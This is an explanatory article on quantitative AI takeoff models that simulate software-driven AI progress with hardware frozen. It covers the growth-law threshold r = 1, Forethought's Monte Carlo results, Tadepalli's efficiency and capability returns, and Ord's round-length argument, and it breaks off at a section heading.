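# Simulated AI progress under a hardware freeze in quantitative takeoff models

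## What it means to freeze hardware in a takeoff model

A takeoff model is a set of equations, usually run as a computer simulation, that projects how fast artificial intelligence improves once AI systems do a growing share of AI research. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from useful to able to do nearly all intellectual work, or well beyond that. An early and detailed example is the Full Takeoff Model by the researcher Tom Davidson, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. Davidson first estimated how much more computation it takes to train an AI that can do every cognitive task than one that can do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from ten to a hundred million times was plausible. The simulation treats this gap as a distance and calculates how quickly the world covers it as spending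 rises, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, with AI speeding up the research as it takes over more tasks. The length of the takeoff is the distance divided by the average speed.

Such models rely heavily on judgment. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later and more elaborate example from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, only some of the parameter values are based on data. The group calls the others intuitive guesses, and defends modeling mainly as a way to let other people see and change its assumptions.

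Chips and software have improved together for years, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how software would have progressed alone. A hardware freeze separates the two in a model by holding the stock of chips constant from some date while software keeps improving. Any further progress in the simulation comes from better algorithms, better data and better ways of using the same machines. If that progress keeps accelerating because each improved AI is also a better AI researcher, the result is a software intelligence explosion. This happens only if the gains from research outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

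The freeze is also a fair approximation for a burst of progress that lasts months, but it gets worse with each further year the simulation runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fixes compute for much the same reason. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes the assumption as conservative, since compute will probably still be growing when AI automates AI research.

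Whether new algorithms need ever more hardware also matters for chip policy. If they do, export controls and other limits on chips could slow AI considerably, but if they don't, such limits may achieve much less (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025). Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 past innovations and the compute behind each, and concluded that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when, according to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability appear. A model run with frozen hardware gives a rough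 idea of how much progress would continue under a limit on chips. It is only rough because the freeze in these models usually covers the compute that one developer spends on research, while a real company under a cap could still move machines from serving customers to doing research.

### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Compute is the hardware available for AI development and the operations it performs, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic). Software efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Forethought counts every source of progress other than additional compute as software: algorithms, data, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), scaffolding (the programs and tools around a model that let it act) and techniques that have a model reason before it answers. Davidson's 2023 model left data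 out, so "software" covers more in some models than in others.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, explains why the two are multiplied. If a new training method needs half as many FLOPs to reach the same result, a developer with the same chips can do what once required twice as many.

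Suppose a developer can spend 10^27 FLOP on a training run, and define the efficiency of its current software as 1. A year later, it has 3.2 times the compute and its software is 3.2 times as efficient, so its next run has an effective compute of about 10^28 FLOP. That is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude (OOM). If its hardware had been frozen, the same software gain would have raised effective compute to only 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, an increase of half an OOM, and the developer would need two years to make the progress that otherwise takes one. This calculation assumes that software would have improved just as fast without the extra chips, which people dispute.

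### Three uses of compute

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small part of the compute used in AI development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Most of the rest pays for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These percentages are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final runs' share of actual FLOP may be somewhat higher.

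The newest use of compute is running AI researchers, which an automated laboratory needs to do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company in an automated future will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run its AIs, 20 percent to generate data and 35 percent for experiments.

A hardware freeze has the least effect on the number of AI researchers, because software gains that reduce the compute a model needs let the same chips run more copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand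 people that frontier companies employ. The estimate holds only if expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than current systems do, which nobody knows yet.

Experiments would still be limited, because 20 million researchers would have to share one company's chips. Careful researchers can pick better experiments, run smaller ones and waste fewer, and how far this makes up for scarce compute is one of the main differences between models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* shows that if labor is a poor substitute for compute, adding researchers speeds up progress only up to a ceiling. The effect of a freeze also depends on which experiments matter. If they are small ones of a fixed size, growing compute has allowed more of them every year, and a freeze ends that. If they are as large as the biggest training runs, growing compute has not allowed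 more of them, because the runs grew as well, so a freeze takes away less than it seems to.

Final training runs for frontier models can take three months or more, and a developer that wants new generations faster on the same chips has to make each run shorter, and so smaller. One variant of Forethought's simulation handles this by using some of the software gains to shorten training. Developers may also avoid part of the problem by improving an existing model further instead of starting again.

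The limit on scale is harder to get around, because some software gains only show up in large runs. Epoch AI gives the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Both runs are tiny by frontier standards, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales. If it does, a developer that cannot increase the size of its largest run misses the gains that larger runs would bring. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates, very roughly, that holding training compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP halves the measured speed of algorithmic improvement.

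"Fixed compute" can mean different things in different papers. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, and Tadepalli says it does not describe bottlenecks in training or experiments. Forethought's simulation fixes the compute for experiments and lets the AI workforce grow in proportion to software. Tadepalli's model could therefore predict an explosion that would actually stall for lack of experiments.

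### Freezes, slowdowns and cuts

A freeze fixes the number of chips, and with it the number of FLOP they can perform in a month. A developer can still do a larger training run by taking longer, so training for a year instead of three months allows a run four times as large. Slower growth is a milder restriction. In the AI Futures Project's proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, nations hold growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and trading permits. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also studies slower growth. Its model makes algorithmic progress depend on investment in compute, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption, so its projections cannot be evidence about whether one would happen. A cut is harsher than a freeze because it takes away chips that a developer already has. The developer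 keeps its best model, so capability does not fall, but experiments, training and AI labor all shrink at once.

The starting date matters at least as much. Most published runs begin the freeze at full automation of AI research, when AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. Some papers call such a system ASARA. Forethought gives a concrete example in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so research labor rises 900-fold. From then on, the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research runs at full strength.

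A hardware freeze that began today would take effect while AI research and development was only partly automated. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. People would have to do or closely direct the rest until software improvements alone automated it, on a fixed stock of chips. In another variant of Forethought's simulation, which follows the approach to full automation, compute grows 4,096-fold (3.6 OOMs) over five years before it levels off. A freeze today would forgo that growth, so a projection that starts at full automation should not be read as a forecast of what would follow a chip limit imposed now.

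### The year of progress

A statement such as "software improves by three OOMs" gives little sense of how much would change, so modelers often translate effective compute into years of progress. One year of progress is the gain in effective compute that a typical recent year brought from hardware and software together, about one OOM in most of these models. Forethought uses this figure and assumes that compute and software each contributed half of recent progress. Three years of progress within one year of frozen hardware therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at the old pace. As past examples of three years of progress, Forethought gives the step from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT and the step from there to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025.

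Estimates differ on how much progress a normal year contains and how much of it comes from hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective training compute at tenfold a year and growth in physical training compute at 4.5-fold. That leaves a factor of only 2.2 for software, so hardware supplies about two-thirds of the year's order of magnitude (OOM). Epoch AI's best guess is that software alone improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Combined with the same 4.5-fold growth in hardware, that makes a year of progress 45-fold, or about 1.7 OOMs, of which hardware supplies only two-fifths. A hardware freeze therefore removes much less of the usual pace under Epoch AI's figure.

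An order of magnitude of effective compute also isn't a fixed amount of ability. Forethought assumes that each doubling will keep improving capabilities as much as it has recently, but concedes that this could be wrong in either direction. A developer can also use the same gain in different ways. Forethought cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how a single measure of software should weigh cheaper AI against more capable AI. Tadepalli objects that quantity cannot always replace quality, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Forethought uses two measures. It estimates that the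 compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every six months, but that software doubles every three months when measured by how many extra AI workers would be equally useful.

The models that use these units fall into a few families. Forethought's simulation begins at full automation and models only software progress. In the AI Futures Model, AI takes over coding first and then research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Compute grows by default, but the user can freeze it. The Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulate an economy in which hardware and software research, investment and automation reinforce one another. Tadepalli adapts equations from growth economics to find the conditions under which progress speeds itself up, then checks them against recent data. Whitfill and colleagues relate growth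 in compute to growth in an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time.

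## Theory: when progress speeds itself up on fixed compute

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better AI to faster AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids the phrase for that reason and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Weak feedback already exists, since AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. The theory is about the strong feedback that a software intelligence explosion needs at a minimum, in which progress would keep getting faster with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff.

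### The growth law

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to AI software, it reads:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it rises. R is research input, the amount of research under way at a given moment, and a is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. Doubling the pace of progress takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if it is 0.5. The exponent β (beta) reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. For example, AI developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and Tadepalli lists this among the easy gains the field has already used up.

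Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, g:

g = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

If the research staff stays the same size, software's growth rate g falls as software improves. With β at 1, software that is twice as good grows half as fast, so steady growth requires ever more research. If research input grows at a constant rate, software eventually grows r = λ/β times as fast as the input, where r is the returns to software research. Each doubling of cumulative research input brings r doublings of software.

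Because r is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from historical data. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared past software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster, which would put r above 1.

### Why the threshold is r = 1

Up to this point, research input comes from outside the equation, because companies hire people. After full automation it is proportional to software, because the same chips run twice as many AI researchers once each needs half the compute. Replacing R with a multiple of S in the growth equation leaves

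g = b × S^(λ − β)

where b is a constant that depends on the amount of compute. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, each improvement slows the next one down. Since r is λ/β, the dividing line is r = 1.

When r is 1.3, doubling cumulative research makes software about 2.5 times as good, which makes the AI workforce about 2.5 times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last, so the larger workforce completes it in less time. When r is 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6-fold, so the next doubling takes longer.

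The table below gives an example in which the first doubling of software takes 100 days and λ is 1. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. This multiplier is a simplified version of a formula in Forethought's simulation.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 days | 135 days | 181 days | 1,449 days | 14.6 years |
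| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 1.3 | 100 days | 85 days | 73 days | 24 days | 1.5 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart after one doubling. After ten doublings, or three OOMs, their timelines differ by more than a decade. When r is 0.7, progress continues but keeps slowing.

The weakest step in the derivation is the assumption that AI labor grows in proportion to software. According to Chan and colleagues, this holds if all software gains reduce the compute needed to run AI, because the same compute then runs proportionally more AI researchers. If the gains instead make AI more capable, the assumption holds only if the added capability is worth proportionally more researchers, which they call potentially questionable. If doubling software quadrupled useful labor, because better researchers are worth more than extra ones, progress would accelerate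 for any r above 0.5.

Accounting for experiments instead lowers r. Forethought models research input as the product of labor and experiment compute, each raised to a power. Compute is constant, so only labor feeds back, and r is multiplied by labor's exponent. The model also assumes that extra labor can make up for missing experiments fairly well. If it can't, scarce compute eventually stops the acceleration, whatever the value of r.

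Chan and colleagues also estimate how quickly progress could accelerate. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of the estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from the recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

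That λ is odd because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated work would make the pace less than double. With the same r, reaching ten times the pace would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and 44 months if it were 0.5. However, the calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers first start work.

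### Whether growing compute changes the answer

Chips will keep arriving in reality, but steady growth in compute should not make an explosion more likely than it is in models that freeze hardware. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and software efficiency, and an explosion requires that sum to keep rising. If physical compute grows by the same percentage every year, its contribution to the sum is constant, so any rise has to come from software. Chips could cause an explosion only if their own growth kept speeding up, for instance because AI was designing and building chip factories ever faster.

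The argument is correct about the threshold, but it leaves something out. More chips also run more AI researchers, so the growth of compute speeds up software. Suppose compute grows at a constant rate c and all of it runs AI researchers. If r is below 1, the growth rate of software no longer falls toward zero. It moves toward a fixed value, c × r/(1 − r), and stays there. Growth is still exponential, so there is no explosion in the strict sense. (If r is exactly 1, steady compute growth does tip the balance, but nothing suggests that r is exactly 1.)

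That fixed value can be very high when r is close to 1. Suppose r = 0.9, λ = 1, and compute and software are each growing by half an OOM a year when full automation begins. If compute keeps growing at that rate, the pace of software progress climbs toward 4.5 OOMs a year and reaches 3.6 after three years. If compute is frozen, the pace falls from 0.5 to 0.36 over the same period. Software gains 1.3 OOMs in those three years with frozen compute and 5.8 with growing compute, which would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

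A hardware freeze has a much smaller effect at r = 0.7, because software never grows more than 2.3 times as fast as compute. When r is above 1, software accelerates even without new chips, and adding chips only makes the acceleration happen sooner. A freeze therefore makes the most difference when r is just below 1.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simple law adds up all AI labor into one number. That is a reasonable simplification once AI can do every research task, but not while some tasks are still beyond it. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, released a preprint that models this earlier stage.

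Tadepalli treats AI research as a large collection of tasks. People can do any of them, but AI can do only a share, and that share is its capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Under these definitions, which differ a little from the usual ones, an AI that starts writing better code on the same compute has become more efficient, because it could already write code. Its capability rises only when it can do a new task. Capability and efficiency both improve as software improves, while compute and human staff stay fixed.

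Research needs all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for neglecting another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another, and Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, a value from the GATE model.

Suppose that AI can do half the research tasks and becomes so efficient that its work takes almost no compute. The human researchers all move to the other half. At the baseline elasticity, total research can never exceed about six times what the people would have managed without AI. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times, and at 99 percent it is about 134,000 times. These limits are high, but greater efficiency cannot raise them. Without further gains in capability, the tasks left to people eventually set the pace, which economists call the Baumol effect.

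On fixed compute, making AI more capable cannot substitute for making it more efficient. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. If its AI learned to do every task but needed as much compute as before for the same amount of work, the company would have the equivalent of at most 2,000 researchers, because it would only be spreading the same machine labor over more tasks. A research staff of constant size makes slower and slower progress, because ideas get harder to find.

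Each kind of progress therefore has its own return, and both must be above 1 for progress to accelerate. In the long run, the lower return determines the pace. The efficiency return is the r of the simple law, with software measured by how much AI labor a unit of compute supplies. The capability return measures how fast the limit imposed by the human tasks rises as research accumulates. If AI could do every task, the condition on the capability return would drop out and the simple law would apply.

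Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07. In the baseline, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than the research staff of frontier companies, which grows about 2.4-fold. The efficiency growth figure is a weighted average of four published estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The lowest by far counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training, and leaving it out would raise the return to about 1.26.

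The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the time horizon, defined here as the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. The estimate also depends on how much research consists of long tasks. The pattern in a set of 96 tasks that METR had people complete implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Together these figures give a capability return of 3.45.

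This is well above 1, but it depends on thin evidence. Only 15 of the tasks took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours, so the model's figure for how much of research consists of projects lasting weeks or months is a guess. There is also no direct estimate of the elasticity between AI and human work on research tasks. And a long time horizon may not mean general research ability. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the horizon could go to infinity while AI still lacked skills that the benchmark does not test, such as creativity or learning on the job.

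To see how much uncertainty in the six inputs matters, Tadepalli drew them all at random 200,000 times from ranges that span the published evidence. Progress accelerated in 49 percent of the draws. In 37 percent, only efficiency improved too slowly for acceleration, in 7 percent only capability did, and in the other 7 percent both did. The lower of the two returns had a median of 0.99.

Whether progress accelerates depends far more on efficiency progress than on any other input. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happened in 85 percent of the draws in the fastest fifth.

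The 49 percent is a share of draws, and Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on judgments about the ranges and about how much weight to give different studies. The inputs also come from different periods. Because the typical return is so close to 1, modest changes to any of these choices could change the figure a lot.

The model omits training and experiment compute, though Tadepalli calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. A broader measure of research input, which Tadepalli takes from Ho and Whitfill, gives compute a weight of two-thirds and labor one-third. In a rough calculation that puts these weights into Forethought's formula and freezes the chips, the efficiency return falls from 1.07 to about 0.26, and progress slows quickly. This is probably too pessimistic, since spending shares are a crude guide to how much experiments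 matter. Forethought tries to allow for compute bottlenecks and still gets a median r of 1.2.

Other omissions may understate the chance of an explosion. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as an efficiency gain. The model also never reaches full automation, because some tasks always remain for people.

By contrast, Chan and colleagues and Ord assume that AI does all the research, so their equations need only one condition. Ord regards the efficiency-only version as a lower bound, because a developer could also use AI research to make AI more intelligent. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency alone can overstate progress, because tasks that humans still have to do slow it down. The disagreement is about whether some research tasks will remain beyond AI's abilities for long. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among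 the obstacles to an explosion and say that nobody has data on which tasks these would be.

### How long each round takes

Ord's equation is the simple law with AI labor equal to compute times efficiency, but Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, though other values don't match. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, for example, the usual r is 2 and Ord's is 1.25.

When r is above 1, the simple law predicts that software reaches infinity on a definite date. In the table's example with r = 1.3, each doubling takes 85 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 680 days. Nobody expects this to happen, but the usual explanation is only that the equation must fail at some point. Ord's more specific explanation is that AI improves in rounds, since a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before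 the next round can benefit. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number of them fit before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so software can't reach infinity by that date, however large the gains are. It could do so only if the rounds shrank toward zero fast enough. Ord uses an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that computers might do the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings are over in four years.

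Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short. Some are quick, such as an AI rewriting the tools around itself, but these cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and training a new model takes months. If each round improves software by the same factor, progress accelerates until the rounds stop getting shorter, then continues as fast exponential growth. If a round can't take less than a month and each one doubles software, the pace would level off at 12 doublings a year, or 3.6 OOMs. That is about seven times the half OOM a year that software has typically contributed, so a minimum round length might not keep the pace manageable. Ord makes the same point about a simple tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into each year.

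In Tadepalli's model, accelerating growth always becomes infinite by a fixed date, but only because the equation uses powers of software. Ord shows that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity. For example, if an AI measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually grow faster than any exponential but would still be finite on every date.

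Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can therefore neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but they could fall later, and low returns could rise. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much shorter the rounds could still get.

### What the threshold leaves open

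The speed of progress depends on its starting pace as well as on whether r is above 1. If fully automated research made the first doubling take 10 days instead of the table's 100, software would gain three OOMs in about 535 days even with r at 0.7. That is slightly sooner than in the r = 1.3 case that began at 100 days. With a fast enough start, slowing progress can therefore stay ahead of accelerating progress, at least for the first few OOMs. A tenfold initial speedup is within the range that Forethought considers likely.

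The size of the total gain depends on factors the growth law leaves out. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits, but that nobody knows how much progress will come first. Of the four obstacles they name, the law includes only diminishing returns. It omits long training runs, hard-to-automate tasks, and shortages of compute or data. METR adds that an acceleration could also fizzle out if AI's gains were specific to research and development, or to work on algorithms. Its researchers do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

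In Forethought's simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software until it reaches zero at the software ceiling, so a more distant ceiling lets progress accelerate over more OOMs. If r starts at 1.3 and the ceiling is 10 OOMs away, progress accelerates for only 2.3 OOMs and then slows for the remaining 7.7. With the same starting r and a ceiling 16 OOMs away, it accelerates for 3.7 OOMs.

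## Simulations that start once AI research is fully automated

Forethought's simulation, which Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden published in August 2025, applies the growth law to a developer that has just automated its research and gets no new chips afterward. Unlike in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, only software changes. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone will deliver at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it will deliver ten.

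### The scenario and its four inputs

The simulation starts when the developer puts its fully automated AI researchers to work inside the company. Research labor immediately rises 900-fold because 30 fast-thinking AIs replace each person.

This starting point is a compromise. If the simulation started when AI had raised research labor only tenfold, takeoff would build up slowly, perhaps over years, and the growth of real-world compute would matter too much to ignore. If it started at a 100,000-fold increase, much of the explosion would already have happened.

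Forethought also assumes that nobody slows the work down, and that the developer never pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or assess legal risk. The results therefore describe how fast a developer could go if it wanted to, and a cautious company would be slower.

Four numbers then determine everything that happens in a run:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
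| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 | How much faster software improves at the start than it did in 2020–2024 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Whether progress then speeds up or slows down |
| Software ceiling | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs | How much software can improve in total |
| Parallel-labor exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | How much extra labor quickens research |

The exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labor doubles overnight. Forethought's value for p is 0.3, so twice the labor makes research only 23 percent faster. It gets this value by multiplying λ, which it sets at 0.6, by labor's share of research input, which it sets at 0.5. Experiment compute makes up the other half of research input.

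None of the four ranges comes straight from data. The initial speed-up relies largely on surveys of a few AI researchers and a simple calculation. The value of r starts from measured progress in computer vision, which the authors adjust several times by judgment. The ceiling is based on a comparison with human learning and a lot of guesswork. The authors know of no good evidence on how much duplicated work slows progress.

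For the first, second and fourth inputs, every doubling within the range is equally likely, so the speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 16 OOMs away. With these ranges, r starts above 1 in 58 percent of draws, and the claim that progress will probably accelerate rests only on this result.

### From one doubling to the next

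The program itself is only a few lines long. It starts with the time software needs for its first doubling and calculates each later doubling from the one before:

length of next doubling = length of current doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

This is the multiplier from the simple growth law, with p in place of λ because research now depends on experiment compute as well as labor. At the middle values, doubling software doubles the AI workforce, which makes research 23 percent faster. But ideas get harder to find, so each percentage gain takes about 19 percent more work. The two effects nearly cancel, and the next doubling takes 96.6 percent as long as the last.

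The parameter p sets how strongly the feedback acts. With λ at 1 and r at 1.3, each doubling would take 85 percent as long as the one before. With p at 0.3, it would take 95 percent as long. A low p makes acceleration gentler when r is above 1 and slowdown gentler when r is below 1.

After each doubling, r also falls by its starting value divided by the number of doublings between software and its ceiling at the start. Acceleration therefore ends after a fraction 1 − 1/r of those doublings, where r is the starting value. That fraction is one-sixth if r starts at 1.2 and 72 percent if it starts at 3.6, the top of the range.

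There is no particular evidence for this steady decline, and Forethought says it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling because further gains need huge experiments that nobody has the chips to run, or they might hold up until software is within an OOM of its limit. The choice matters a lot, since if r stayed at 1.2 throughout the median run, software would cover all 11 OOMs in ten and a half months.

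### The median run, worked by hand

The median run uses the middle value of each of the four inputs, and a reader can follow it with a calculator after converting years of progress into doublings. The simulation measures software by the extra AI workers it is worth, and by that measure software has recently doubled four times a year. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so a full year of progress counts as eight doublings. The middle value for the ceiling is 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings.

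A footnote in the paper gives four doublings a year instead, but these are doublings of effective training compute, two from hardware and two from software. Each is worth about two doublings of labor. Four doublings are a 16-fold gain, a generous rounding of the usual tenfold. Using the footnote's four directly in the simulation would not fit the published results. Even the most distant ceiling would be 64 doublings away, or eight years of progress, but some published runs reach ten years.

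The first doubling takes three months divided by the initial speed-up of 8, which is three-eighths of a month, or about 11 days. The formula gives the rest:

| Month | Doublings so far | Years of progress so far | r | Length of the current doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11 days |
| 5 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 9 days |
| 12 | 35 | 4.4 | 0.72 | 17 days |
| 24 | 47 | 5.9 | 0.56 | 58 days |
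| 36 | 51 | 6.4 | 0.50 | 137 days |

The first year brings slightly more than four years of progress, almost all of it from the initial speed-up. If software had kept improving at eight times its old pace, it would have doubled 32 times in the year, which is exactly four years of progress. Software progress accelerates for less than five months, peaking at 10.7 times its pace before automation, up from 8 times at the start.

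After that, the hardware freeze and the approaching ceiling slow progress. In the second year the developer gains only another year and a half of progress. From about month 21, each doubling takes longer than the six weeks it used to take when hardware and software were both improving. From month 29, software improves more slowly than it did when people did the research, even though AI labor has grown enormously.

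Four years of progress is a lot when AI already matches human researchers at the start. Forethought illustrates a slightly larger gain of six years, which the median run reaches after about 26 months. Greenblatt estimates that six years of progress would turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one.

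Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress, and Forethought contrasts this with its own forecast of several OOMs. In the median run, though, progress stops accelerating after 1.8 OOMs, and the rest of the gain comes as progress slows. If "explosion" means only the accelerating part, the two views are fairly close.

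### What the random draws produce

Forethought runs the model many times, drawing all four inputs at random each time, a technique known as a Monte Carlo simulation. It then looks for the best year and the best four months in each run:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

The authors say that at most one significant figure deserves to be taken seriously, which is why they usually quote 60 and 20 percent.

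Making three years of progress in one year takes 24 doublings, or an average of six times the old software pace. The initial speed-up is at least sixfold in 60 percent of draws, close to the 57 percent of runs in the table that make this much progress. Some runs with a smaller speed-up accelerate enough to get there, and about as many with a larger one slow down too soon. The simulation's best-known result therefore mostly reflects the guess about the initial speed-up. If that guess is too high because experiments hold AI researchers back more than the survey respondents expected, the 57 percent is too high as well.

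The feedback loop matters more for the four-month figures. Making three years of progress in four months requires software to advance at an average of 18 times its old pace, and only 21 percent of draws have an initial speed-up that large. Since 41 percent of runs make that much progress, at least about half of those runs must start below the required pace and accelerate.

Fitting ten years of progress into one year takes 80 doublings. The ceiling has to be more than ten orders of magnitude away, which it is in only 60 percent of draws, and r has to stay high until software is close to the ceiling. With the middle values for the ceiling and the speed-up, raising r from 1.2 to 2.4 is enough. Such a run covers ten years of progress in less than six months, and at its fastest, software doubles about every five hours. With r at 1.2 and everything else the same, software makes well under seven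 years of progress in three years.

No run can reach 30 years of progress, because the most distant ceiling in the range is 16 OOMs away, and the ceiling range is the input that Forethought trusts least. Forethought says that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as usual and could be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift. Thirty years of progress would need either a ceiling 30 OOMs away or, more likely in Forethought's view, a new kind of AI that improves greatly without much more effective compute. The simulation includes neither, so it can't be evidence against them.

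The authors also compared their results with AI 2027's takeoff forecast, whose median is eight months from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. By their rough conversion, that is six years of progress in eight months and about ten years in 13 months. They give about a 20 percent chance to a faster explosion, so AI 2027's median would be in the aggressive part of their range.

### Retraining and a gradual start

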